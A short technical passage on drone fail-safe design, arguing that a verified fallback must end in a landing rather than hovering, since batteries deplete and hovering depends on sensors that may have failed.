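Hovering cannot be a drone's final fallback state, because the induction argument for fallbacks requires a state that the robot can hold indefinitely, and a hovering drone runs out of battery. Hovering in place also requires a position estimate, so a sensor fault that triggers the stop may also make hovering impossible. The checked fallback therefore has to end on the ground, and at every decision the software must confirm that the drone has enough energy left to reach a clear landing spot.
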